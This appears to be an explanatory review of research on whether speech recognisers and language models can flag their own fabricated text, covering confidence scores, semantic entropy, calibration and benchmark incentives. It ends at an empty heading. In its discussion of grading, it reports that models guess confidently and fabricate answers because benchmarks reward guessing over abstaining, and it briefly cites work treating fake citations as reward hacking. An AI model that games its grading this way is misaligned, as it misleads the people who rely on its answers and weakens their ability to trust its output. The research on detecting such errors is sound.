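# Can transcription and text-generation systems reliably flag their own fabrications?

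## Fabricated spans and the ways a system can flag them

Speech recognisers turn recorded speech into text, and large language models write text in answer to a prompt. Clinicians sign notes that such systems drafted, and lawyers quote their transcripts. Both sometimes insert words that have no basis in the recording, the source text or fact. Researchers usually call this hallucination, but "fabricated span" is more exact because the invented part is often one phrase in an otherwise sound output. A system that marked those phrases would show a human checker where to look. Whether systems can do this and whether it helps people check better are separate questions, each with its own evidence.

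In April 2023, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues ran a recording of someone saying "pick the bread and peanut butter" through Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser. The recording came from AphasiaBank, an archive of interviews with people who have the language disorder aphasia and with a comparison group. *Careless Whisper* (2024) reports that the transcript begins "Take the bread and add butter" and continues "In a large mixing bowl, combine the softened butter." The first sentence contains misrecognitions, which are errors that still resemble the sound spoken ("take" for "pick", "add butter" for "peanut butter"). The second sentence is a fabricated span, because nobody in the recording said anything like it.

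A reader without the audio has a better chance of catching a misrecognition than a fabrication. A misrecognition follows sound more than sense, so it often looks odd, and saying it aloud may be enough to recover the original. Koenecke and colleagues give the example of "orchestra violence", which most readers would silently correct to "orchestra violins". The mixing-bowl sentence is harder to catch because it is grammatical, stays on the subject of food, and has no original to recover. This is only a tendency, since "fifteen" in place of "fifty" reads naturally, and one of the fabrications in the same study includes the odd web address SnowBibbleDog.com.

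Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026), in *HALAS*, give the most careful definition. They ran 3,611 clips from company earnings calls through seven recognisers and paid ten annotators to mark every stretch of text with "no phonetic correspondence" to the audio. Two annotators worked on each clip independently and a third settled disputes. Agreement before arbitration was high, at 0.87 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Most of what they marked was unremarkable, and on average the ten most common phrases, such as "okay" and "thank you", made up 55% of a recogniser's fabrications. The researchers also used GPT-2, an older language model, to score how surprising each transcript was as English, but the scores barely separated the transcripts with fabrications from those without.

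Other researchers define fabrication differently. In *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination*, Sayed, Singh and colleagues (2026) count a transcript as a hallucination if it is fluent and substantially off topic. In one of their examples, a recogniser transcribed a sentence about how birds still look like a dinosaur as things about "her" that look like a "diamond sword". This counts as a hallucination because it is off topic, even though "diamond sword" sounds fairly close to "dinosaur". In *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift*, Atwany, Waheed and colleagues (2025) had pairs of people classify 500 transcripts, chosen for their high error rates, and the two people in a pair agreed only 71% of the time. A detector's score therefore depends partly on whose definition was used to label the transcripts.

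### How the text comes out

Whisper has two parts. An encoder converts up to 30 seconds of audio into a series of numerical vectors. A decoder then writes the transcript one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step the decoder computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. In the notation of *Improving Rare-Word Recognition of Whisper in Zero-Shot Settings* (2025) this is

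$$p_i = P(y_i \mid y_{<i}, h, c)$$

where $y_{<i}$ is the text so far, $h$ is the encoded audio and $c$ is a handful of control tokens that set the language and the task. In the simplest mode the decoder takes the most probable token, appends it and repeats, until the most probable token is the one that ends the transcript. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, the paper that introduced Whisper, call the decoder "an audio-conditional language model". It learned from 680,000 hours of audio and transcripts from the internet, and so it learned what transcripts usually contain as well as what words sound like.

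The probabilities at each step sum to 1 whatever the audio contains. If $h$ carries little information, because the speaker has paused or noise covers the voice, the text so far and the patterns of the training data determine which continuation ranks highest. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) notes that this continuation can even have a high probability. In *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, Zolkepli (2026) fed Whisper 42 clips of empty-room noise, and large-v3 wrote words on 61.9% of them. Radford and colleagues found that early Whisper models wrote plausible but almost always wrong names for the speakers, because many training transcripts included speakers' names. A short extra round of training on transcripts without such labels removed the behaviour.

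Whisper can decline to transcribe a segment by predicting a "no speech" token, and OpenAI included some speechless segments in the training data. But Radford and colleagues found that this token's probability was not enough on its own to identify silence, so they combined it with a cut-off on the average token probability. Zolkepli points out that vLLM, software commonly used to run models in production, has no setting for either.

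A recogniser that loses contact with the audio does not always invent fluent text. In *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026), researchers masked 30% of the audio. Whisper-small produced 51,797 insertions, 86% of them in loops that repeat a phrase. A recogniser built on the language model Qwen3 produced 1,353, but these were mostly sentence completions and substituted content, which are harder to spot. Wav2Vec2, which has no language model, produced phonetic garble. Sayed and colleagues damaged two other recognisers in several ways and found no fluent fabrication in the 354 outputs they classified. Bypassing the last block of the encoder gave garbled fragments in one and repetition loops in the other. Loss of contact with the audio therefore seems necessary for fluent fabrication but not sufficient. Fluent fabrication probably also requires a decoder that writes good sentences. This is a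 problem because Radford and colleagues suspect that Whisper's strong decoder is partly why it is robust.

A language model works in the same way, but from a prompt instead of audio. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, discuss questions about very obscure facts, such as which American television station first showed a particular Canadian reality series. An answer that begins "It debuted on" needs a station name next, and the training data contains many station names in that position. The model could instead write that it does not know, but Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models guess because training and the standard tests reward guessing over admitting uncertainty.

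### Fabricated relative to what

In *Hallucination Benchmark for Speech Foundation Models*, Koudounas, La Quatra and colleagues (2025) insist that a speech recogniser's output should be faithful to the audio, whether or not what the speaker said is true. If a patient says "fifty milligrams" and is mistaken about her dose, the correct transcript is still "fifty milligrams".

A summary or a clinical note should contain only what its source document supports. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) classifies departures from the source under faithfulness. A summary that adds the correct year to a report that gave no year is accurate but still goes beyond its source. When a model answers a question from memory, its answer can only be judged against facts about the world. Kang and colleagues call failures of this kind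 factuality hallucinations, and they separate claims that contradict known facts from claims about things that do not exist.

The evidence a checker needs depends on what the output is supposed to match. A reviewer can quickly check a transcript against the recording, if someone has kept it, but a claim about the world may have no obvious source to check it against. Tools that write notes from conversations first transcribe the audio and then summarise the transcript. If the speech recogniser invents a symptom, the language model can faithfully include it in the note, and comparing the note with the transcript won't reveal the error.

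### Where a self-flag comes from

A self-flag marks part of a system's output and comes from that same system. Kang and colleagues sort the available methods into four groups by the signal each uses.

Token probability needs the least extra computation, because the decoder already calculates it. Researchers often score a passage of $m$ tokens by the geometric mean of the token probabilities, $\exp\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i} \ln p_i\right)$, as *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) does. Averaging can hide a low probability on the one token that matters. For example, nine tokens at 0.99 and one at 0.10 still give a mean of about 0.79.

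Verbalised confidence is the confidence a language model states when asked how sure it is. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) prompts models for a percentage alongside the answer and also examines hedging in ordinary words. A recogniser such as Whisper only transcribes, so it cannot answer a question about how sure it is.

Measuring disagreement among samples requires running the same input several times. The simplest score is the share of runs that give the most common answer. Semantic entropy refines this by grouping the answers by meaning and measuring how widely they spread across the groups, so two wordings of one answer do not count as a disagreement. Koenecke and colleagues also looked for fabrications by comparing runs. In their second run, in May 2023, the sentence about bread and butter was unchanged, but the mixing bowl was gone and the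 transcript now included an instruction to dip something "in the mixed egg wash". They acknowledge that their count is probably too low, because this method would miss a fabrication that was identical in both runs.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to detect a property, such as fabrication, from a model's internal states. *From Text Metrics to Model Internals* (2026) trains probes on the layers of Whisper's decoder. Probes need labelled examples for training and access to the model's internal states. Companies that sell a model as an online service generally do not give this access.

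Other checks use outside evidence. A separate program can test whether a stretch of audio contains speech, a search engine can look for a cited article, and a person can replay the recording. Such evidence can contradict a system's output even when its confidence is high. A self-flag, by contrast, works only if something inside the system differs between accurate and invented passages. A probe uses no outside evidence when it runs, but it learns from labels that often come from people who checked the output against the audio. A second recogniser is also not fully independent of the first. In the *HALAS* data, Barański and colleagues found thirteen phrases that appeared among the fabrications of all seven recognisers.

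### Measuring a flag

Most self-flags start as a confidence score, a number from 0 to 1 attached to a word or passage as an estimate that it is correct. Calibration is agreement between the scores and actual accuracy: of all the words scored 0.8, 80% should be right. The usual measure is expected calibration error. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) defines it by sorting $n$ items into bins $B_m$ with similar scores and averaging the gap between accuracy and mean score in each:

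$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Discrimination is how well the score ranks right items above wrong ones. Its usual measure is AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which has a simple reading. Draw one right item and one wrong item at random, with scores $C^+$ and $C^-$. Then, as *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) sets out,

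$$\mathrm{AUC} = P(C^+ > C^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(C^+ = C^-)$$

so that 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking.

A score can be perfectly calibrated but fail to discriminate between right and wrong words. Suppose a recogniser gets 95% of words right and gives every word a score of 0.95. All the words fall in one bin, where accuracy and mean score are both 0.95, so the calibration error is zero. But every comparison between a right word and a wrong one is a tie, so the AUC is exactly 0.5. In a 1,000-word transcript, about fifty words are wrong, but any threshold on the score flags either all 1,000 words or none.

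Yona and colleagues make the same point with a constant score of 0.6, and they argue that real language models have a milder form of the problem. The AUC values they collected from earlier work on factual questions mostly lie between 0.70 and 0.85. They simulated a well-calibrated model that is wrong 25% of the time and has an AUC of 0.71. Withholding enough low-confidence answers to cut its error rate to 5% also discarded 52% of the correct ones. The loss was still about 28% at an AUC of 0.85, and it fell below 5% only at 0.95 or more.

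In use, a flag is either on or off. Precision is the share of flags that are right, recall is the share of errors that are flagged, and F1 is their harmonic mean, $2PR/(P+R)$. All three measures depend on where the designer sets the threshold for flagging. Precision and F1 also depend on the base rate, the share of items that are fabricated, which is easy to overlook when comparing studies.

In the study by Koenecke and colleagues, 1.4% of the audio segments produced a fabrication. Out of 10,000 such segments, a detector that catches 80% of fabrications and wrongly flags 5% of sound segments would catch 112 of the 140 fabrications and raise 493 false alarms, for a precision of 19% and an F1 of 0.30. Fabrications are more common in the *HALAS* test set, at 22.6%, because its makers picked clips on which the recognisers disagreed. On that set, the same detector would reach a precision of 82%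 and an F1 of 0.81, although its AUC would be unchanged.

Low base rates reduce precision in practice too. Sayed and colleagues tested a simple rule that compares a transcript with the correct text and fires, in nearly every case, because the two share no run of four words. On one recogniser it fired 116 times over roughly 10,000 utterances, and 8 of those were fluent fabrications, a precision of 7%. They estimate its recall at 22%. Most of the other flagged utterances were short and contained an ordinary recognition error, where one wrong word was enough to prevent any four-word match. The rule also had the correct text, which a system never has when it flags its own output.

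Given that result, evidence for self-flags has to show that they find fabrications, including the ones to which the system gave high probability. A good score on all errors pooled together doesn't show this, because a detector can get one largely by catching misrecognitions. The evidence must also show that people use the flags well. The goal is appropriate reliance, which means accepting correct outputs and rejecting wrong ones. The failure that matters most here is overreliance, which means accepting wrong outputs. Even with accurate flags, readers could still rely too much on the output if they tire of false alarms or assume that unflagged text is correct. For example, if the bread-and-butter transcript had "Take" underlined but not the fabricated sentence about the mixing bowl, a reader might correct the one word and approve the fabrication.

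## What a token probability can reveal in theory

A token probability measures how likely the next token is under the model, given the input and everything the system has already written. It isn't the probability that the finished statement is true, or that anyone said it. Accurate output usually has high token probabilities, because training on good transcripts teaches a recogniser to assign high probability to the words people say. But a system can also assign high probability to an invented phrase or low probability to a correct one.

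### An invented surname

Suppose a speech recogniser transcribes a consultation in which nobody names a doctor, but one 20-token sentence in the transcript mentions a "Dr Hathaway". The surname takes three tokens, "Hath", "aw" and "ay", with probabilities of 0.15, 0.98 and 0.99. The other 17 tokens have probabilities of 0.95 each. "Hath" scores low because hundreds of surnames could follow "Dr". After "Hath", hardly any surname except Hathaway fits, so the last two tokens score higher than the genuine words around them. Those two probabilities are correct as predictions of how the name continues, but they give no information about whether it belongs in the transcript.

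A tool that marks whole sentences needs a single number for each. The log probability of a text $s$ of $N$ tokens, given an input $x$, is the sum

$$\log P(s\mid x)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(s_i\mid s_{<i},x)$$

and the length-normalised log probability divides this sum by $N$. The plain sum penalises length. Twenty tokens at 0.95 have a joint probability of 0.36 and a hundred have 0.006, although no single token is more doubtful. Dividing by $N$ removes the effect, but Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, admit that the practice has little theoretical justification.

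The natural-log probabilities of the tokens in the Hathaway sentence sum to −2.80. The normalised value is −0.14, equivalent to a geometric mean probability of about 0.87. If "Hath" had also had a probability of 0.95, the mean would have been 0.95. An accurate sentence whose tokens all had a probability of 0.86, perhaps because the speaker phrased things oddly, would therefore look more doubtful than the sentence with the invented doctor.

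Scoring each word separately helps, but a word's score still depends on how its token probabilities are combined. The lowest of the three token probabilities in "Hathaway" is 0.15, their product is also about 0.15, and their geometric mean is 0.53. A tool that flags words scoring below 0.5 would flag the name if it used the minimum or the product, but not if it used the geometric mean.

If the transcript mentions Dr Hathaway again, "Hath" might now score 0.9 because the name is already in the text. The same thing happens within a longer fabrication, such as the mixing-bowl sentence that Whisper added to the bread and peanut butter. After "In a large mixing", the word "bowl" is very likely in almost any English text, whatever is on the recording. A low token probability is therefore more likely to mark the start of a fabrication than to cover all of it. It also doesn't prove that anything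 is wrong, since a real but unusual name, spoken quickly, could score 0.15 too.

### Alternatives and split wordings

A token probability describes only the token that the decoder wrote. Token entropy also takes in the alternatives:

$$H_i=-\sum_{v}P(v\mid s_{<i},x)\,\ln P(v\mid s_{<i},x)$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Take two tokens that both have a probability of 0.5. For one of them, a single rival holds the other 0.5, as when the audio could be "fifteen" or "fifty". For the other, fifty rivals hold 0.01 each. The entropies are 0.69 and 2.65. The second pattern is what one would expect where the audio hardly constrains the word at all, so entropy might help to tell a fabrication from a misrecognition. It does nothing for "aw" and "ay", though, because almost no alternatives remain by then.

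A correct statement can score low when several wordings share the probability. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of "computer" and "PC". If the right answer to a question is a computer, a model might put 0.28 on "computer", 0.25 on "PC", 0.40 on the wrong answer "typewriter" and 0.07 on other strings. The two correct wordings total 0.53, but "typewriter" is still the most probable string.

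*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) shows that such splitting cannot change a multiple-choice result if the total probability of strings outside the list is smaller than the gap between the two leading options. If the options here are "computer" and "typewriter", the gap is 0.12 but strings outside the list have a total probability of 0.32, so splitting can change the result. Transcription probably has less of this problem because the audio determines most of the wording, but probability can still be split between "OK" and "okay" or "15" and "fifteen".

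### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy gets round the problem of wording. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) introduced it, and Farquhar and colleagues developed it further. A language model puts two sampled answers in the same group if each implies the other. The method then adds up the probabilities within each group $c$ and computes the entropy over groups:

$$P(c\mid x)=\sum_{s\in c}P(s\mid x),\qquad \mathrm{SE}(x)=-\sum_{c}P(c\mid x)\,\ln P(c\mid x)$$

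Some providers do not reveal token probabilities. For their models, a discrete version uses the share of samples in each group as $P(c\mid x)$.

One of the examples in Farquhar and colleagues is a question about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib. The model sometimes gave the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, G12D. Suppose that six of ten answers name G12C, three name G12D and one names G12V. The discrete semantic entropy is

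$$-(0.6\ln 0.6+0.3\ln 0.3+0.1\ln 0.1)\approx 0.90$$

If all ten answers were worded differently, the entropy computed over exact strings would be $\ln 10\approx 2.30$, even if they all meant the same thing.

| Ten sampled answers | Group sizes | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| All correct | 10 | 0 |
| Six correct, three with one error, one with another | 6, 3, 1 | 0.90 |
| Ten different meanings | 1 each | 2.30 |
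| The same error every time | 10 | 0 |

No threshold on semantic entropy can separate the first row from the last. Even if the model gives the error only 95% of the time, all ten samples will contain it in about 60% of trials ($0.95^{10}\approx 0.60$), and the estimated entropy in those trials will be zero.

Farquhar and colleagues accept this limit. They try to detect only what they call confabulations, which are wrong answers that vary arbitrarily with the random seed. They exclude errors that a model repeats because it learned them from its training data. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) puts the limit in statistical terms. Semantic entropy measures the spread of answers under one model, called aleatoric uncertainty, but leaves out uncertainty about the model itself, called epistemic uncertainty. A different model that fitted the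 training data equally well might give another answer, and resampling the first model would not show this.

Grouping answers by meaning can also go wrong. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a model answered "1998" in one sample and "1 October 1998" in others. The method counted these as different meanings, so it flagged a correct answer. Grouping still seems worthwhile. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, Farquhar and colleagues measured an average AUC of 0.79 for semantic entropy and 0.69 for entropy without grouping.

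### Temperature scaling

A decoder first computes a raw score $z_v$ for each token and then converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p_v=\frac{e^{z_v/T}}{\sum_u e^{z_u/T}}$$

$T$ is the temperature, normally 1. A higher value flattens the probabilities and a lower one sharpens them. Temperature scaling chooses the $T$ at which confidence best matches accuracy on a set of labelled examples, then uses that value for every prediction.

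With two options, setting $T=2$ replaces the odds with their square root. A confidence of 0.90 means odds of 9 to 1, which become 3 to 1, or 0.75. A confidence of 0.98 means odds of 49 to 1, which become 7 to 1, or 0.875. If the items at 0.90 were right 75% of the time and the items at 0.98 were right 87.5% of the time, the new scores are perfectly calibrated. But the items stay in the same order, so the AUC doesn't change. A wrong item that started at 0.98 still ranks above a right one that started at 0.90.

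With a full vocabulary, temperature scaling can slightly change how tokens rank by probability. Of the two tokens at 0.5 described earlier, the one with a single alternative stays at 0.5 when $T=2$, while the one with fifty alternatives drops to 0.12. Scaled probabilities can therefore reflect some of the same information as entropy. But if an invented token and a genuine one have the same probability and the same distribution over alternatives, they get the same score at every temperature.

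A model's calibration often needs this kind of repair after later training. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show that the model was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, cites earlier work in which models trained on human feedback looked miscalibrated until the researchers tuned a single temperature setting.

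A correction fitted to one kind of question may not work for another. Moon took a score based on asking a model whether its own answer was true, recalibrated it on one set of trivia questions and applied it to a different set. At a required confidence of 0.75, this did worse than telling the model it could reply "I abstain".

### Why a model trained on true text still makes errors

Kalai and colleagues tie a model's errors to the question that a flag has to answer, namely whether a given text is valid. They start with pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text from a large corpus. Take a finite set of plausible texts, divide it into valid texts $\mathcal{V}$ and errors $\mathcal{E}$, and assume that the training data contain no errors at all. Now set up a test called Is-It-Valid. Half its items come from the training distribution and half are errors picked uniformly at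 random, and a classifier has to say which are which. A language model can do this job if one counts a text as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$. Kalai and colleagues prove that

$$\mathrm{err}\;\ge\;2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}-\frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|}-\delta$$

Here $\mathrm{err}$ is the probability that the model generates an error, and $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ is its misclassification rate on the test. $\delta$ is a weak measure of miscalibration that compares the total probability the model and the training distribution each place on texts above the threshold.

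The proof has two cases, because the classifier can fail by accepting an error or by rejecting a valid text. Each error that it accepts makes up $1/(2|\mathcal{E}|)$ of the test, but the model generates that error with a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, so the error's share of the output is at least twice its share of the test. When the classifier rejects valid texts, the training distribution must put some probability on texts below the threshold, and a calibrated model has to put the same total probability on texts below the threshold. Each valid text below the threshold has a probability of at most $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, so valid texts can account for at most $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ of that total, and the rest must fall on errors.

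For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, they derive a more concrete bound from the singleton rate $\mathrm{sr}$, the fraction of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. It builds on an estimator by Alan Turing, in which the share of items seen once indicates how much remains unseen. With $N$ training examples, and with 99% probability,

$$\mathrm{err}\;\ge\;\mathrm{sr}-\left(\frac{2}{K}+\frac{6\ln N+35}{N^{1/2}}+\delta\right)$$

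where $K$ is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, or 364 for birthdays. Kalai and colleagues summarise the result by saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of them wrong. The correction terms matter for smaller datasets. If $\delta$ is zero, a singleton rate of 20% guarantees an error rate of about 18% for 100 million examples but only about 8% for one million. Kalai and Vempala, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, had already proved a related result for a simpler setting without questions or abstentions.

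The argument holds only if $\delta$ is small. Kalai and colleagues point out that if $\delta$ were large, rescaling the probabilities of the texts above the threshold would reduce the training loss, so ordinary pretraining should remove most of the gap. This reasoning does not apply to later training. The singleton bound also assumes that facts are independent, that each has only one wording, and that the questions come from the same distribution as those in the training data. Kalai and colleagues concede that the last assumption is unrealistic but expect more errors when it fails.

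Invented references are common, which does not fit the singleton bound. Books and articles tend to appear in many places, such as web pages, CVs and other papers' reference lists, so few should be singletons. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a later version of the argument, published in *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) suggest that the network may be a poor way to store such records.

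These errors may still be easy to flag. A calibrated model that knows nothing about a person's birthday, and answers anyway, would give each date a probability of about 0.3%. Its answer would nearly always be wrong, but the low probability would be a sign that it was a guess. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Kalai's birthday three times, it gave three different dates, so repeated sampling would have exposed the guess. In one respect, though, flagging is harder than the test in the theorem. The test uses random errors, whereas a flag has to find errors in the model's own output, which are mostly ones to which the model gave a high probability.

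### Why grading rewards guessing

Later training reduces many of these errors, and Kalai and colleagues attribute the rest to how developers test their models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's answer has probability $q$ of being correct, guessing earns $q$ points on average and abstaining earns 0, so guessing scores higher whenever $q$ is above zero. Nine of the ten influential benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining.

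Two OpenAI models show the effect on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The model o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and abstained on the rest. By accuracy alone, o4-mini ranks higher, but if each correct answer earned a point and each wrong answer lost one, it would score about −56 per 100 questions and GPT-5-mini about −5. A model that abstained on every question would score 0, higher than both.

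Speech recognition has a similar incentive to guess, because its standard measure, word error rate, counts wrong, missing and added words equally. If a recogniser cannot make out a spoken word, a wrong guess and a gap each count as one error, while a correct guess counts as none. Writing a word scores worse than writing nothing only where nobody spoke.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold $t$ in the question itself, together with a matching penalty. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$. Answering then pays on average only if

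$$q-(1-q)\frac{t}{1-t}>0$$

which simplifies to $q>t$. The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 0.5, 3 points at 0.75 and 9 points at 0.9. They call a model behaviourally calibrated if it makes the right choice at every threshold. An auditor can check this by comparing accuracy and error rates across thresholds, without asking the model for a percentage.

*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) extends the scheme to models that do state a confidence $c$. The reward is a weighted sum of the scores for every threshold below $c$. If the weight at threshold $t$ is $1-t$, a correct answer earns $c-c^2/2$ and a wrong one loses $c^2/2$. For a model whose true chance of being right is $q$, the expected reward is $qc-c^2/2$, which is highest when the model states $c=q$.

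In the *Nature* version, Kalai and colleagues tested a safeguard on four leading models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4. Each model answered twice and abstained if it judged its two answers inconsistent. The safeguard looked harmful under ordinary grading, where Grok 4's accuracy fell from 0.49 to 0.36. With a stated threshold of 0.5, it raised Grok 4's score from 0.22 to 0.26 and improved the other three models' scores as well. Without the safeguard, the models abstained more as the threshold rose, but still so rarely that all four scored below zero at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9.

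### Objections and replies

Several researchers have concluded from theoretical results that hallucination is inevitable. Kalai and colleagues reply that this holds only for base models, which have had no training beyond pretraining. One could build a system that looks up answers in a fixed database, does sums with a calculator and says "I don't know" to everything else. Such a system would avoid hallucinating but would not be calibrated in the theorem's sense. Yona and colleagues object that abstaining means withholding correct answers, though they do not dispute that it is possible.

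Their alternative is to keep the uncertain answers and hedge each one to match the model's internal confidence in it. On this view, only an unhedged error is a hallucination. Kalai and colleagues partly agree. They call the division into correct, wrong and abstaining a simplification, and they acknowledge that people who use these models rarely state a threshold.

There is still little evidence that incentives cause fabrication. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues name two causes, a model's inability to retrieve a fact and the reward for not abstaining, but do not separate their effects experimentally. The review *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026) treats the effect of rewards as one of five hypotheses. It calls for experiments that randomly assign different rewards and then count fabrications, useful answers and needless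 abstentions on the same questions.

Moon's results are a bigger problem for the proposal because they suggest that some models do not adjust to the threshold they are given. Moon tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 0.75, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point. Moon then told the models the probability that a candidate answer was correct, so that they only had to compare it with the threshold. They averaged 0.04 on a scale where 1 means following the rule and 0 means the threshold has no effect. These models are small, and the four larger ones that Kalai and colleagues tested did respond to the threshold. Still, a high abstention rate could come from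 the wording of the prompt alone.

A model may have usable information about its errors and fail to act on it. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports that models' stated confidence stayed stable as the penalty for errors rose and ranked answers about as well as before, so a worse signal does not explain their failure to abstain. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found a closer link between confidence and abstention in GPT-4o. Without a stated threshold, the model became more likely to abstain as its recalibrated confidence fell, and was equally likely to answer or abstain at about 77%. These findings favour flagging errors by reading the confidence score directly and applying the threshold outside the model.

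Training might close the gap, but researchers disagree about whether one model can learn to follow every threshold. Kalai and colleagues argue that a single model could perform best at every threshold if the question states which one applies. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) sets out to train such a model. It describes an earlier attempt whose researchers blamed their failure on noise from varying the threshold during training. It also cites an argument that one model lacks the capacity to suit every level of risk tolerance.

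### Confident fabrications

Even a model that complied perfectly with a confidence threshold would still produce the fabrications to which it gives high confidence. Yona and colleagues call these "honest mistakes" and think that only more knowledge can remove them. Their share limits how many fabrications any flag based on token probability can catch. Suppose that 30% of a recogniser's fabricated spans contain no token with a probability below 0.9. A flag that fires below 0.9 misses all of those, however well calibrated the scores are. Raising the cut-off to 0.96 would catch some of them, but it would also mark all 17 genuine tokens in the Hathaway sentence. The real figure depends on the system and on what it has to transcribe or answer. Theory alone does not give it, so researchers have to find fabrications and check the confidence the system gave them.

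## Speech recognition confidence scores tested against ordinary errors

Researchers have compared speech recognisers' confidence scores with hand-checked transcripts since at least the 1990s. Most of this work groups fabrications with misheard words, so the results mainly show how well the scores identify misheard words. The results still matter for fabrications, because a tool that uses low confidence to flag invented text will also flag anything else that scores low.

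### How recognisers score a word

Older recognisers kept many possible transcripts in a lattice, a network in which each path is one transcript with its own probability. In *Finding consensus in speech recognition*, Mangu, Brill and Stolcke turned the lattice into a confusion network, which lines up the paths so that competing words share a slot. A word's confidence, or posterior probability, is the total probability of the paths that have that word in that slot.

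In one example, the speaker said "I'm doing fine". The most probable transcript was "I do inside", which had a probability of 0.16 and got every word wrong. But six of the ten leading transcripts began with "by", and their combined probability was 0.45. "Doing" reached 0.49 in the second position and "fine" reached 0.28 in the third. Taking the most probable word in each position gives "by doing fine", which has only one error. The scores would not have worked well as flags here, because the wrong word "by" scored higher than the correct word "fine".

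Posteriors from lattices also tend to be too high, since a lattice leaves out many possible transcripts. Ragni, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Confidence Estimation and Deletion Prediction Using Bidirectional Recurrent Neural Networks*, corrected them with a decision tree that mapped each score to a more realistic one. On Georgian telephone calls, this raised normalised cross-entropy from −0.376 to 0.256. That measure is positive if the scores predict correctness better than a constant guess and negative if they do worse. The AUC stayed at 0.831 because the mapping did not change how the words ranked by confidence. A neural network that also used word durations and the surrounding words raised the AUC to 0.847.

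End-to-end recognisers such as Whisper use one network to turn audio into text. Their usual confidence score is softmax confidence, the probability the network assigns to the chosen token. Each token's probability depends on everything before it, so the alternatives branch like a tree. Qiu, He and colleagues (2021), in a paper on predicting which words a recogniser has left out, explain that this branching makes it hard to get good word posteriors, the probabilities of individual words given the audio.

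Softmax confidence is often too high, but it can also be too low. Many recognisers use beam search, which keeps several partial transcripts and picks the one with the best total score. The winning transcript can contain a token that ranked second or third at its own step. Jia and Van hamme (2026) point out in *Leveraging Beam Search Information for Confidence Estimation in E2E ASR* that the token in rank $r$ has a probability of at most $1/r$. A correct token that ranked second therefore can't score above 0.5.

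The third approach is to train a separate estimator, usually a small network, on labelled transcripts to predict whether each word is right. *Learning Word-Level Confidence For Subword End-to-End ASR* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2021) tested one on about 14,000 Google voice searches. Softmax confidence had an AUC of 0.873, while an estimator that also used the encoded audio and eight candidate transcripts reached 0.941.

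### From word pieces to words

As the "Hathaway" example showed, a word's score depends on how a tool combines the scores of its pieces. Researchers disagree on which method is best. In *Pisets*, Bondarenko, Grebenkin and colleagues (2026) found that the minimum and the product worked equally well for Whisper on Russian lectures, and better than the mean. Jia and Van hamme chose the mean because it adjusts for word length. *An evaluation of word-level confidence estimation for end-to-end automatic speech recognition* (2021) recommends applying temperature scaling, computing the negative entropy of each token's distribution, and summing the results over the word.

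Comparing word pieces can also produce wrong labels for training an estimator. Suppose a recogniser builds "morning" from "mor" and "ning", but the reference transcript splits it into "morn" and "ing". A piece-by-piece comparison finds two errors in a correct word. If the speaker says "good" and the recogniser outputs "go", the piece "go" counts as correct because it matches the start of "good", even though the word is wrong.

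Labelling whole words avoids both problems. Qiu and colleagues take a word's confidence score from its last piece, where their network can also use the earlier pieces. *Word-level confidence estimation for RNN transducers* (2021) instead gives every piece the whole word's label and averages the predicted scores.

### Nine systems on the same recordings

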